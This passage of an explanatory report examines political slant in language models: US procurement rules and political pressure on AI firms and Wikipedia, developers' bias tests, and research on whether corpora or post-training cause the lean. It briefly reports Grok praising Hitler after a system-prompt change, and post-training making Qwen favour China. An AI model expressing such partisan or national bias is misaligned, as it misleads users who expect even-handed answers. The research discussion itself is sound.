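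The word "intentionally" in the draft would have discouraged the most obvious way to correct an unintended partisan tilt in a corpus. Neutral news sites refuse AI crawlers more often than partisan ones, so a developer that does nothing may end up with a more partisan corpus. That developer would not have broken the rule, because it did not intend the tilt. A developer that noticed the tilt and gave neutral outlets more weight would have made a deliberate decision about political text, and an official who disagreed about which outlets were neutral could have called that decision partisan.

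Industry groups objected for a different reason. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that a coalition of contractors argued that companies which merely resell or operate someone else's model can't guarantee its neutrality. The Business Software Alliance wanted to limit the duty to "commercially reasonable efforts". The June draft also let the government run unannounced tests and required it to reveal its benchmarks only if it used biased results to take action against a contractor, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

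The final clause is milder. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it no longer bans embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend the model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any change to the model that materially increases its bias.

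The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It departs from GSA's existing regulations, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. For now, a company that sells models to the US government can train on any political text, but it doesn't know exactly how officials will test the resulting model. That uncertainty is a much stronger reason to be careful than to change the corpus, since post-training can also improve a test score.

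One provision of the clause might make corpora more visible. Contractors don't have to impose the foreign-control requirements on the makers of "fully open" models. A model counts as fully open only if its training datasets are public, so releasing the weights alone isn't enough. The exemption probably does more to help projects that were already open than to persuade others to publish their corpora.

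### Correction or intimidation?

The case for the order is that a buyer may specify what it buys. A government that uses chatbots to summarise evidence or answer citizens' questions has good reason to want them even-handed. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. If models already lean one way, asking for neutrality corrects a bias that developers introduced or failed to notice.

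Critics think the government is politicizing AI, which is what it accuses developers of doing, as Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* argues. The order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and all its examples show bias in the same political direction. Trump also appealed to companies that aren't federal contractors. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him encouraging "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in technology.

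I think the criticism applies more to the order than to the rules that implement it. The December guidance left out the reference to diversity when it restated the neutrality principle, and GSA removed a similar reference from its clause in June 2026. As written, the final rule applies equally to left-wing and right-wing slant. But a company trying to predict what officials will object to will probably take the order into account too.

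### Demands for records

State and congressional officials have applied pressure without making new rules. In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Someone had asked the companies' chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism", and three of the chatbots put Trump last. In *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, his office described this as possible consumer fraud, on the grounds that the companies advertise their products as neutral.

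Bailey asked for all internal records on how "inputs are selected, curated, or censored". Those inputs might well include training data, so his request concerns the corpus more directly than anything in the federal order does. But his evidence was thin. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and a single answer can't show whether the corpus, post-training or a live web search produced it.

Bailey described the demand as protecting Missourians from deception. Reason, a libertarian magazine, called it harassment of companies for failing to spread pro-Trump propaganda. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* discusses it alongside an inquiry by Representative Jim Jordan, who had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products. Bailey's complaint, by contrast, was in effect that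 companies censored too little. A company worried about both men could most easily satisfy them by having its chatbot decline to rank presidents, without changing the corpus.

Bailey has since left office, and his demand doesn't seem to have led to any published records. If the companies did hand over documents about their data, those would be the best available evidence on the flak hypothesis.

### What developers report changing

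Three large developers published political tests of their models in 2025, and all three tests measured answers.

Meta came closest to blaming the corpus. When it released Llama 4 in April, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated subjects because of the training data available on the internet. The improvement it reported was a drop in refusals, which a developer can achieve without changing the pretraining text. Llama 4 declined under 2 percent of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7 percent for Llama 3.3.

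In October, OpenAI described a test for political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure would be low even for a fairly slanted model.

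Anthropic's November test used 1,350 pairs of requests for the same help, written from opposing political viewpoints. A model passed a pair if it treated both requests equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, while GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic used one of its own models as the main grader but checked the results with others. It attributed Claude's even-handedness to its system prompt and to post-training that rewards certain character traits.

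A month later, the federal guidance gave pairs of political prompts as an example of a bias test that agencies could ask about. Companies that want government contracts therefore have an incentive to do well on such tests. None of the three companies attributed its improvement to adding or removing sources. Political pressure may have encouraged these efforts, but the timing is weak evidence of that because the companies also have customers of all parties.

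Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, made the clearest statement about changing a corpus for political reasons. In June 2025, after complaining that Grok's answers relied on mainstream media, he wrote that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, correct its errors and train on the result. If xAI did this, it would fit Herman and Chomsky's ownership filter better than flak. The company's best-known intervention that summer was a much simpler instruction in Grok's system prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims, which xAI withdrew after the chatbot praised Hitler.

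### Wikipedia's list of sources

Pressure can also act on the people who write the text. Wikipedia is an obvious target because developers value it highly. GPT-3's training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times, but through less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text.

Much of the dispute is about the "perennial sources" list, where Wikipedia's volunteer editors record discussions of whether outlets are reliable enough to cite. According to Legis1, the list treats CNN and MSNBC as reliable but Fox News as unreliable on politics. Olohan (2025), in *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*, says the list is in effect a blacklist of right-leaning outlets. Olohan writes for a conservative media-monitoring group that has campaigned against the list.

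In October 2025, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, to complain of left-wing bias on the site. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia* lists the effect on AI systems among his concerns. He also cited research from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cruz Says Wikipedia Has ‘Left-Wing Bias’* (2025). That research found that Wikipedia used somewhat more negative language around the names of right-leaning politicians. A count of negative words can't show whether this reflects bias or differences in what the politicians did.

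Defenders of the list think it measures accuracy. Beutler Ink's *Between Musk and the Machines* grants that Wikipedia accepts left-wing sources more broadly, but argues that several of the rejected conservative outlets, including Breitbart and The Daily Caller, have spread hoaxes without retracting them. Beutler Ink is a consultancy that works on Wikipedia articles for clients, so it has an interest in the site's reputation. Jacob Rogers, a Wikimedia lawyer, told Ars Technica that much of Cruz's letter rested on misunderstandings (*Ted Cruz doesn’t seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*).

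Both sides could be partly right. Low-accuracy outlets may be more common on the right, and editors may also forgive mistakes more readily in outlets they agree with. To find out, someone would have to compare how the list rates left-wing and right-wing outlets with similar records of errors and corrections.

### Asking who the editors are

The House inquiry into Wikipedia is more worrying than the argument over the list. In August 2025 the House Oversight Committee (2025) asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records about manipulation by foreign states and academic institutions. It also requested names, IP addresses and activity logs for editors sanctioned by the Arbitration Committee, Wikipedia's highest disciplinary body.

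The committee had some grounds for concern. It cited research on the Pravda network, whose sites were referenced on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress opens investigation into Wikipedia over foreign efforts to ‘manipulate’ information*. It also cited an Anti-Defamation League report on antisemitic and anti-Israel editing. Members of Congress had raised that report in April, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Wasserman Schultz (2025), a Democrat. They described a group of about 30 editors who made more than 1.5 million edits over ten years, and noted that language models use Wikipedia's content in their answers.

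Removing propaganda from Wikipedia would improve any corpus that includes the site, but the Foundation could have supplied its policies and its analysis of foreign campaigns without identifying anyone. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) argues that Congress has no constitutional authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. Even an unsuccessful demand for editors' identities might frighten volunteers. An editor who fears that a committee will learn her name could switch from Gaza to a less contentious subject, and developers would not see that anything was missing.

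The dispute has continued through 2026. Twin Cities News Talk's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026) reports that in June, Wikipedia blocked Sanger, one of its best-known critics, after he campaigned for reforms against bias. In late November, RealClearPolitics promoted new criticism of the site's "well-documented progressive bias" in *Wikipedia's War on Neutrality* (2026).

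It isn't clear that this pressure has changed Wikipedia's text. But Wikipedia, unlike a corpus, keeps a public history of its pages, including the sources list, so the effects of political pressure would be easiest to test here. Researchers could check whether editors changed their ratings of sources after the letters of 2025, whether citations to the disputed outlets rose, and whether experienced editors left contentious articles.

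### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia, in October 2025 with roughly 885,000 articles. xAI's Grok model writes and checks the text. Many early articles were adapted from Wikipedia, some almost word for word, so a developer who adds Grokipedia to a corpus is partly giving more weight to Wikipedia's content.

Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared the two encyclopedias soon after the launch and found that Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, especially in articles that weren't adapted from Wikipedia. This finding relies on the disputed ratings, but some of the examples don't. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, which few people on either side would defend as a reference, 42 times, and the conspiracy site Infowars 34 times. These numbers are tiny for an encyclopedia of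 that size.

Other companies' chatbots have begun to cite Grokipedia. In January 2026, The Guardian asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and the model cited Grokipedia nine times. The citations came from live search, so they don't show that OpenAI trained on Grokipedia. Common Crawl's public index would show how many Grokipedia pages are available to developers who use that archive. Checking whether those pages pass quality filters would take more work, but I suspect many do, because chatbot-written articles in the style of an encyclopedia are close to what those filters select.

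## What political slants do models show, and how much comes from the corpus?

Language models usually give answers somewhat left of centre when researchers ask them political questions. How far left depends on the model, the country whose politics define the centre, and especially the form of the question.

### Questionnaires, open answers and paired prompts

The oldest way to measure a model's political slant is to give it a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, and the test-taker agrees or disagrees with each, mildly or strongly. The answers produce an economic score and a social score, each from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave this test and ten others to 24 chat models. Their Political Compass scores averaged −3.7 for economics and −4.2 for social questions. Most of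 the other tests also placed the models left of centre, but the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrists.

Other researchers ask models for ordinary writing and then classify the position it takes. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, three framings of each, and 3,916 templates from real users' writing requests to make about 2.5 million prompts. A third method uses pairs of prompts with the same request for help, written from opposing political viewpoints, as in Anthropic's test of even-handedness.

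The three methods can give different results for the same model. For the port strike, a questionnaire might have the model agree or disagree that dockworkers have too much power. An open request might be for a school essay about the strike, and a pair of prompts might be for one speech supporting the dockworkers and one supporting the port authority. A model that disagreed with the statement every time but wrote a balanced essay and two equally good speeches would look left-wing on the questionnaire and neutral on the other two tests.

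Forced choices also exaggerate small preferences. A model that gives "disagree" a probability of 55 percent and "agree" 45 percent will disagree in every trial if it always produces the likelier answer. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of this format. When Tam gave the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences, many of them political, it wrote balanced text every time. But "artefact" seems too strong. If the forced answers keep falling on the same side, there must be a cause, and some users do ask chatbots for a single answer, as these tests do.

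Wording also matters within each method. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) therefore asks models questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's attitudes, in several wordings and classifies their free-text answers. It cites earlier work in which multiple-choice and free-text answers followed different patterns.

### Slants in recent models

The political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. These ratings measure perceived slant, which can differ from actual unfairness because people can perceive an accurate statement as slanted.

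*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a test that the Washington Post ran in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers and both sides in 57 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave one-sided left answers more often than one-sided right ones. The right-wing social network Gab says it built its chatbot, Arya, on Christian values and conservative principles, yet Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. Gab presumably didn't want this, so the lean probably came from Arya's training data or from a model that another company had trained.

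Two studies from October 2026 give very different pictures of OpenAI's models. In one, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent. GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. OpenAI said the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Both models searched the web, and Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers, so its picks can't be attributed to the corpus alone.

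In the other study, from Sweden, researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared the 148,000 texts with the positions of Sweden's parties. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), five of the models usually landed near the middle, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. Most of the contrast with Convovo's result probably comes from the task, since the models in the Swedish study could write balanced texts. The comparison with Swedish parties may also matter, because a text in the middle of Swedish politics, on public health care for example, could count as left-leaning in the United States.

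The people or models that score the answers can have their own slant. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a union. Versions of Grok, GPT and Claude scored the responses from −100 (right) to +100 (left), and Claude was also one of the models tested. Seven of the eight models scored between 25 and 39, and Grok scored −8, which was not significantly different from zero. But the judges gave a deliberately balanced response 15.5 points, so zero isn't neutral on this scale. Measured from the balanced response, Claude was 9 points to the left, Llama 23 to the left and Grok 23 to the right. This correction makes most of the models look more moderate and Grok less so, but it rests on a single control response.

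Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests of seven chatbots with political quizzes. Apart from Grok, the chatbots hadn't changed much as politics in Washington shifted. This is some evidence that political pressure hadn't greatly affected models' answers by the time of the tests.

### How much of a corpus is political?

The most thorough count comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, by Tanise Ceron and colleagues. They classified between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six open datasets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They processed all of one post-training dataset, which was small enough, and took random samples from the other five, leaving out code and mathematics. "Neutral" includes both centrist political writing and documents with no political content.

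| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preferences | Post-training OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

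On average, 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents and 2.5 percent of the post-training documents were politically engaged, but the political content in the post-training data was much more lopsided.

Two language models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, classified the documents by partisan terms, party positions, and which aspects of a subject each document covered or left out. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, the document counted as political. If one chose left and the other right, Gemma's label took precedence. On 2,923 news articles labelled by people, this method found 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. The true ratios may therefore be higher than those in the table.

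Errors on neutral pages could have the opposite effect. The classifier mislabelled 14 percent of the neutral news articles as left or right. Its error rate on the whole web must be much lower, because most neutral pages have nothing to do with politics. But neutral pages make up about 94 percent of Dolma 3. If the classifier had mislabelled 1.8 percent of them as left-leaning and none as right-leaning, those errors would account for the whole gap in Dolma 3. The researchers also tested it on 145 web documents, none of them neutral. Errors this one-sided seem unlikely, so the direction of the result is probably right, though its exact size is less certain.

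As a check, Ceron and colleagues matched web addresses to 94 popular American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 percent of the matched documents in the three corpora that record addresses. This is weaker support than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79 percent) were left-leaning. The check also counted only documents the classifier had already labelled left or right.

Ceron and colleagues then used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to identify each document's position on eight policy issues. These are their counts for RefinedWeb, arranged so that the left-leaning position always comes first:

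| Left-leaning position | Documents for it | Documents against it | Share for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 79% |
| A liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | 76% |
| Opposition to free-market policy | 1,153 | 397 | 74% |
| Opposition to spending restraint | 689 | 287 | 71% |
| A larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | 68% |
| An open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 61% |
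| Opposition to "law and order" policy | 919 | 705 | 57% |
| Opposition to limits on migration | 280 | 234 | 54% |

The leftward lean is strong on the environment and civil rights but slight on policing and migration. Under this scheme, a charity's page arguing for equal pay counts as left-leaning, although many conservatives also support gender equality. Part of the measured lean may therefore reflect broad public agreement on some issues.

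These counts contain errors. On 200 human-checked documents, the classifier's precision (the share of its labels that were correct) averaged 78 percent and its recall (the share of true cases it found) averaged 84 percent. Two human annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

### Do models take the same positions as their corpora?

To compare models with their corpora, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They put each statement to a model in 72 wordings, 30 times each, and averaged the 2,160 answers on a scale from −1 (always opposes) to 1 (always supports). For a corpus, the equivalent score is

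$$\text{stance}=\frac{s-o}{s+o}$$

where $s$ documents support a policy and $o$ oppose it. RefinedWeb's score for environmental protection is $(839-217)/(839+217)=0.59$.

Across the eight issues, the average correlation between models' scores and those of their training data was 0.88. The correlation was 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and Dolma 3, and 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile. The Pythia result was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers. With only eight issues, the estimates are imprecise, and Falcon's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

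The main weakness, which a larger sample of issues would not fix, is that the four pretraining corpora also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average. A model's positions would therefore match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. The models and the corpora might simply resemble what people usually write about these subjects. Ceron and colleagues accept that the association they found doesn't establish a cause.

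### Training on partisan text

To show that the corpus causes a slant, researchers have to change the training text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. Three were news (left-leaning, centre and right-leaning), and three were posts from Reddit forums (left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning). The researchers removed posts that a classifier rated as hateful, so that any shift would come from ordinary partisan writing.

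Training on left-leaning or right-leaning text generally moved the models in that direction on the Political Compass. The largest shift came from posts on left-leaning Reddit forums, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a 20-point scale. Most shifts were far smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.6 points and news changed it by 0.6. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

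This is good evidence that partisan text can change a model, and the experiment that continued training Llama on Chinese state-scripted news supports the same conclusion. Both experiments put the slanted text at the end of pretraining, where it probably has the most influence. RoBERTa also can't hold a conversation, only fill in missing words, so Feng and colleagues scored it on whether it gave a higher probability to words like "agree" or words like "disagree" in a blank.

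The shifts also affected the results when Feng and colleagues trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation. The left-leaning versions were stricter about claims from right-leaning media and more lenient towards those from left-leaning media, and the right-leaning versions did the opposite. Developers use similar small models to filter training data, so a slant in one model could in principle affect the corpus for the next.

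A more realistic experiment would be to train two models from scratch, one on Dolma 3 and one on a version of it with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents. Making that version would mean deleting only about 1.7 percent of the corpus. Comparing the two models would show how much of a model's left lean disappears when its corpus is balanced, which none of the existing studies can show.

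### Does post-training create the slant?

Some researchers think most of the slant comes from post-training. Rozado found that five base models, unlike the 24 chat models, showed no clear left lean. But 42 percent of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11 percent for the chat models, and a model that answers nearly at random will look centrist. Rozado calls this part of the study inconclusive.

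Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, offer stronger evidence, though about countries rather than parties. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open models from American, French and Chinese developers. In a typical scenario, one country's military aircraft enters another's airspace and the second country shoots it down. The model must pick the country that acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, the one that acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and kept only the 31 scenarios in which models usually answered the two questions consistently.

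Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 base model favoured neither China nor its opponents. The chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1, and telling it to answer as neutrally as possible weakened this preference but didn't remove it. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model towards its developer's country or region, though with so few families this could be chance. Qwen's was the only chat version that clearly favoured China.

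The Qwen result is hard to explain by the corpus alone, but the paper's title claims too much. A base model may have learned preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge. Tam's work on Llama 3.1 shows how this can happen. The base model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's voice, and continued one about the ACLU, a civil liberties group, by writing as "we". It called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and called Medicare for All, a public health insurance plan, a disaster. A model that imitates both camps can appear neutral on average even if it isn't neutral on any single prompt.

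The chat version replaced these voices with balanced summaries. To measure what had changed inside the model, Tam used 190,491 tweets from members of Congress to find a pattern of internal activity that separates the parties. On the 84 prompts, the chat version's range along that pattern was less than a quarter of the base model's. The pattern was still present in the chat version, and amplifying it could bring partisan text back. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the model's partisan knowledge from its answers without erasing it. The result comes from one small model. The pattern was also derived from the chat version, so the comparison is a little unfair to the base model.

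On left-right questions, there is more evidence that the lean exists before post-training. Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model took the same sides as the later versions, only more weakly. In *PoliticsBench*, a Qwen base model scored 25.7 and its chat version scored 26.1. These comparisons would be misleading if the base models had already seen instructions and answers during pretraining. Bladon and Bent suspect this happened with one model in their own study.

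Post-training can still quickly change which positions a model expresses. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained the same Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular sets of example answers. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised a small Llama model's average probability of answering neutrally about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. Later training on preferences usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets expressed similar values.

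The corpus and post-training shares of a model's slant overlap. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models learn neutrality from WildChat because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A new model trained on those answers learns partly from GPT-3.5, and so indirectly from GPT-3.5's corpus. Pretraining also affects the reward models that score answers during post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma have different value biases, and traces the difference to the base models. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data.

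*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the aims of post-training themselves produce a left lean. If so, balancing the corpus would not remove it. Grok's answers in 2026 suggest that a developer can move a model a long way to the right, although it isn't clear how much of the shift came from post-training and how much from live search.

The corpus probably gives a model its range of political views and a weak default slant, and post-training determines which views users see and how strongly the model expresses them. Post-training may matter more for loyalty to particular countries, as it evidently did for Qwen. Nobody has yet quantified either contribution.

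### Why opt-outs haven't made models lean right

Training corpora and most models measure as left-leaning, although opt-outs by news outlets should make corpora more partisan and perhaps more right-wing, since neutral outlets refuse AI crawlers most often and right-leaning outlets least often. These findings are compatible for several reasons.

Refusals change a ratio that started well to the left. Suppose a corpus has two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. If it loses 19.6 percent of the left-leaning text and 4.1 percent of the right-leaning text, matching the rates at which news outlets refuse GPTBot, the ratio falls to

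$$2\times\frac{1-0.196}{1-0.041}=1.68$$

The corpus has moved right but still leans left. To reach parity, it would have to lose about 52 percent of its left-leaning text.

The real effect is probably smaller, because much political writing doesn't come from large news outlets. The 94 outlets that Ceron and colleagues matched supplied only about a fifth of the politically engaged documents in Dolma 3. The rest came from sources such as smaller news sites, blogs and campaign groups. If the refusal rates applied to only a fifth of the text on each side, the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.94.

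The studies also measure different things. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti rated sources, while Ceron and colleagues rated documents. A neutral newspaper publishes opinion columns from both sides, and a right-leaning one publishes football results. When a neutral newspaper opts out, the corpus mainly loses reporting that Ceron's classifier would label neutral, the same label it would give recipes and software manuals, so the ratio of left to right documents hardly changes. When sites are rated by their audience, strongly left and strongly right ones also opt out at almost the same rate. Opt-outs would therefore thin out the centre and leave the left-right ratio about the same.

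The Pile and RefinedWeb, with ratios of 2.55 and 2.27, date from before refusals began to rise in August 2023, so refusals had little or no effect on them. The corpus for the previous OLMo model had a ratio of about 2.75, while the newer Dolma 3 has a ratio of 1.77. The newest corpus is therefore the least left-leaning, as one would expect if left-leaning outlets were opting out more. But the developers also used different sources and filters, so this could easily be a coincidence.

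None of this explains why the starting ratio was so high. The most likely reason is that the available text already leaned liberal. Feng and colleagues found that older models trained largely on books were more socially conservative than later ones trained on web pages, and suggest that modern web text is more liberal. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) points to news media, academic writing and social platforms, which it says tend to skew liberal, particularly in English. Neither study tests this explanation directly. Academics, journalists and others who write a lot of public text may have different politics from the rest of the population, so their views could be overrepresented even if no crawler or filter favors them.

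Ceron and colleagues think that curation has only a limited effect, because corpora with different filters take such similar positions. Their correlation of 0.96 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a filter that removed half of the right-leaning documents on every issue would make the whole corpus more left-leaning but might barely change the correlation across issues. The share of right-leaning documents is more informative. It is 28 percent of the political text in the Pile and 38 percent in Dolmino 3, so the choice of sources and filters may shift the balance by about ten points but never reverses it.

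These ratios also would not reveal a preference that every filter shared. But the evidence so far suggests that the left lean comes mainly from the supply of text and less from curators' choices.

### Countries and languages

If models learned their politics separately from each language's text, they should answer political questions differently in different languages. The evidence conflicts. *Multilingual Political Views* reports that models were most left-wing and libertarian in English, and more centrist or right-leaning in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found almost no differences between Western languages. It also found that when models were given a political slant using only English data, the slant carried over to the other languages.

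The choice of languages may explain some of the conflict. The subject of the questions probably matters too, since Waight and colleagues found large differences between languages when they asked about a country's own leaders and institutions. A model can draw on its huge supply of English text to answer general questions, such as those about taxation, in any language, but it may have little English text about the president of Turkmenistan.

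In Bladon and Bent's study, five of the seven chat models favoured China more when the prompt was in Chinese, but the increase wasn't reliably larger than in the base models. The clearest change was in the French model Mistral, which went from disfavouring France by about 4 to 1 in English to favouring it by about 1.6 to 1 in French. Even this result is uncertain, because Mistral rarely gave either permitted answer in English.

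The researchers also tested the models on countries that don't exist. Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, a name that sounds Chinese, and least favoured Bretherland, which sounds English. Mistral most favoured Bretherland. The models can't have memorised facts about these places, so part of their preference must come from cues as slight as the sound of a name. Removing articles about particular disputes from a corpus would probably not remove this kind of preference.

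### Religion and class

Religious slants are hard to separate from political ones because the two are mixed in the corpus. Ceron and colleagues found that Christianity was a prominent topic in right-leaning documents, along with taxation and gun laws, while left-leaning documents dealt more with racial and sexual minorities, housing and renewable energy. A developer who removed right-leaning pages would also remove a lot of Christian writing, and removing left-leaning pages might also remove writing by minorities.

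Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on left-leaning and right-leaning news, then tested how well they detected hate speech. The version trained on right-leaning news scored higher on hate speech against Christians (89.6 versus 87.8), while the version trained on left-leaning news scored higher on hate speech against Muslims (90.0 versus 88.7). The differences are only a point or two, but they are in the direction one would expect from the training text.

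There is much less evidence about class. Bladon and Bent cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models' survey answers correlate with the demographics of people overrepresented in web text. GPT-3's quality filter also gave slightly higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier areas. But nobody seems to have trained matched models with and without text by poorer or working-class writers and compared their answers.

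Questionnaires are a poor substitute for examining the text a model writes, because a model can give answers that favor a larger welfare state and still describe a strike mainly as a problem for employers. Researchers could look for this by having base models complete a neutral report on a port strike several hundred times from its first sentence, then counting how often the dockworkers explain their demands before the port authority explains what the strike costs.
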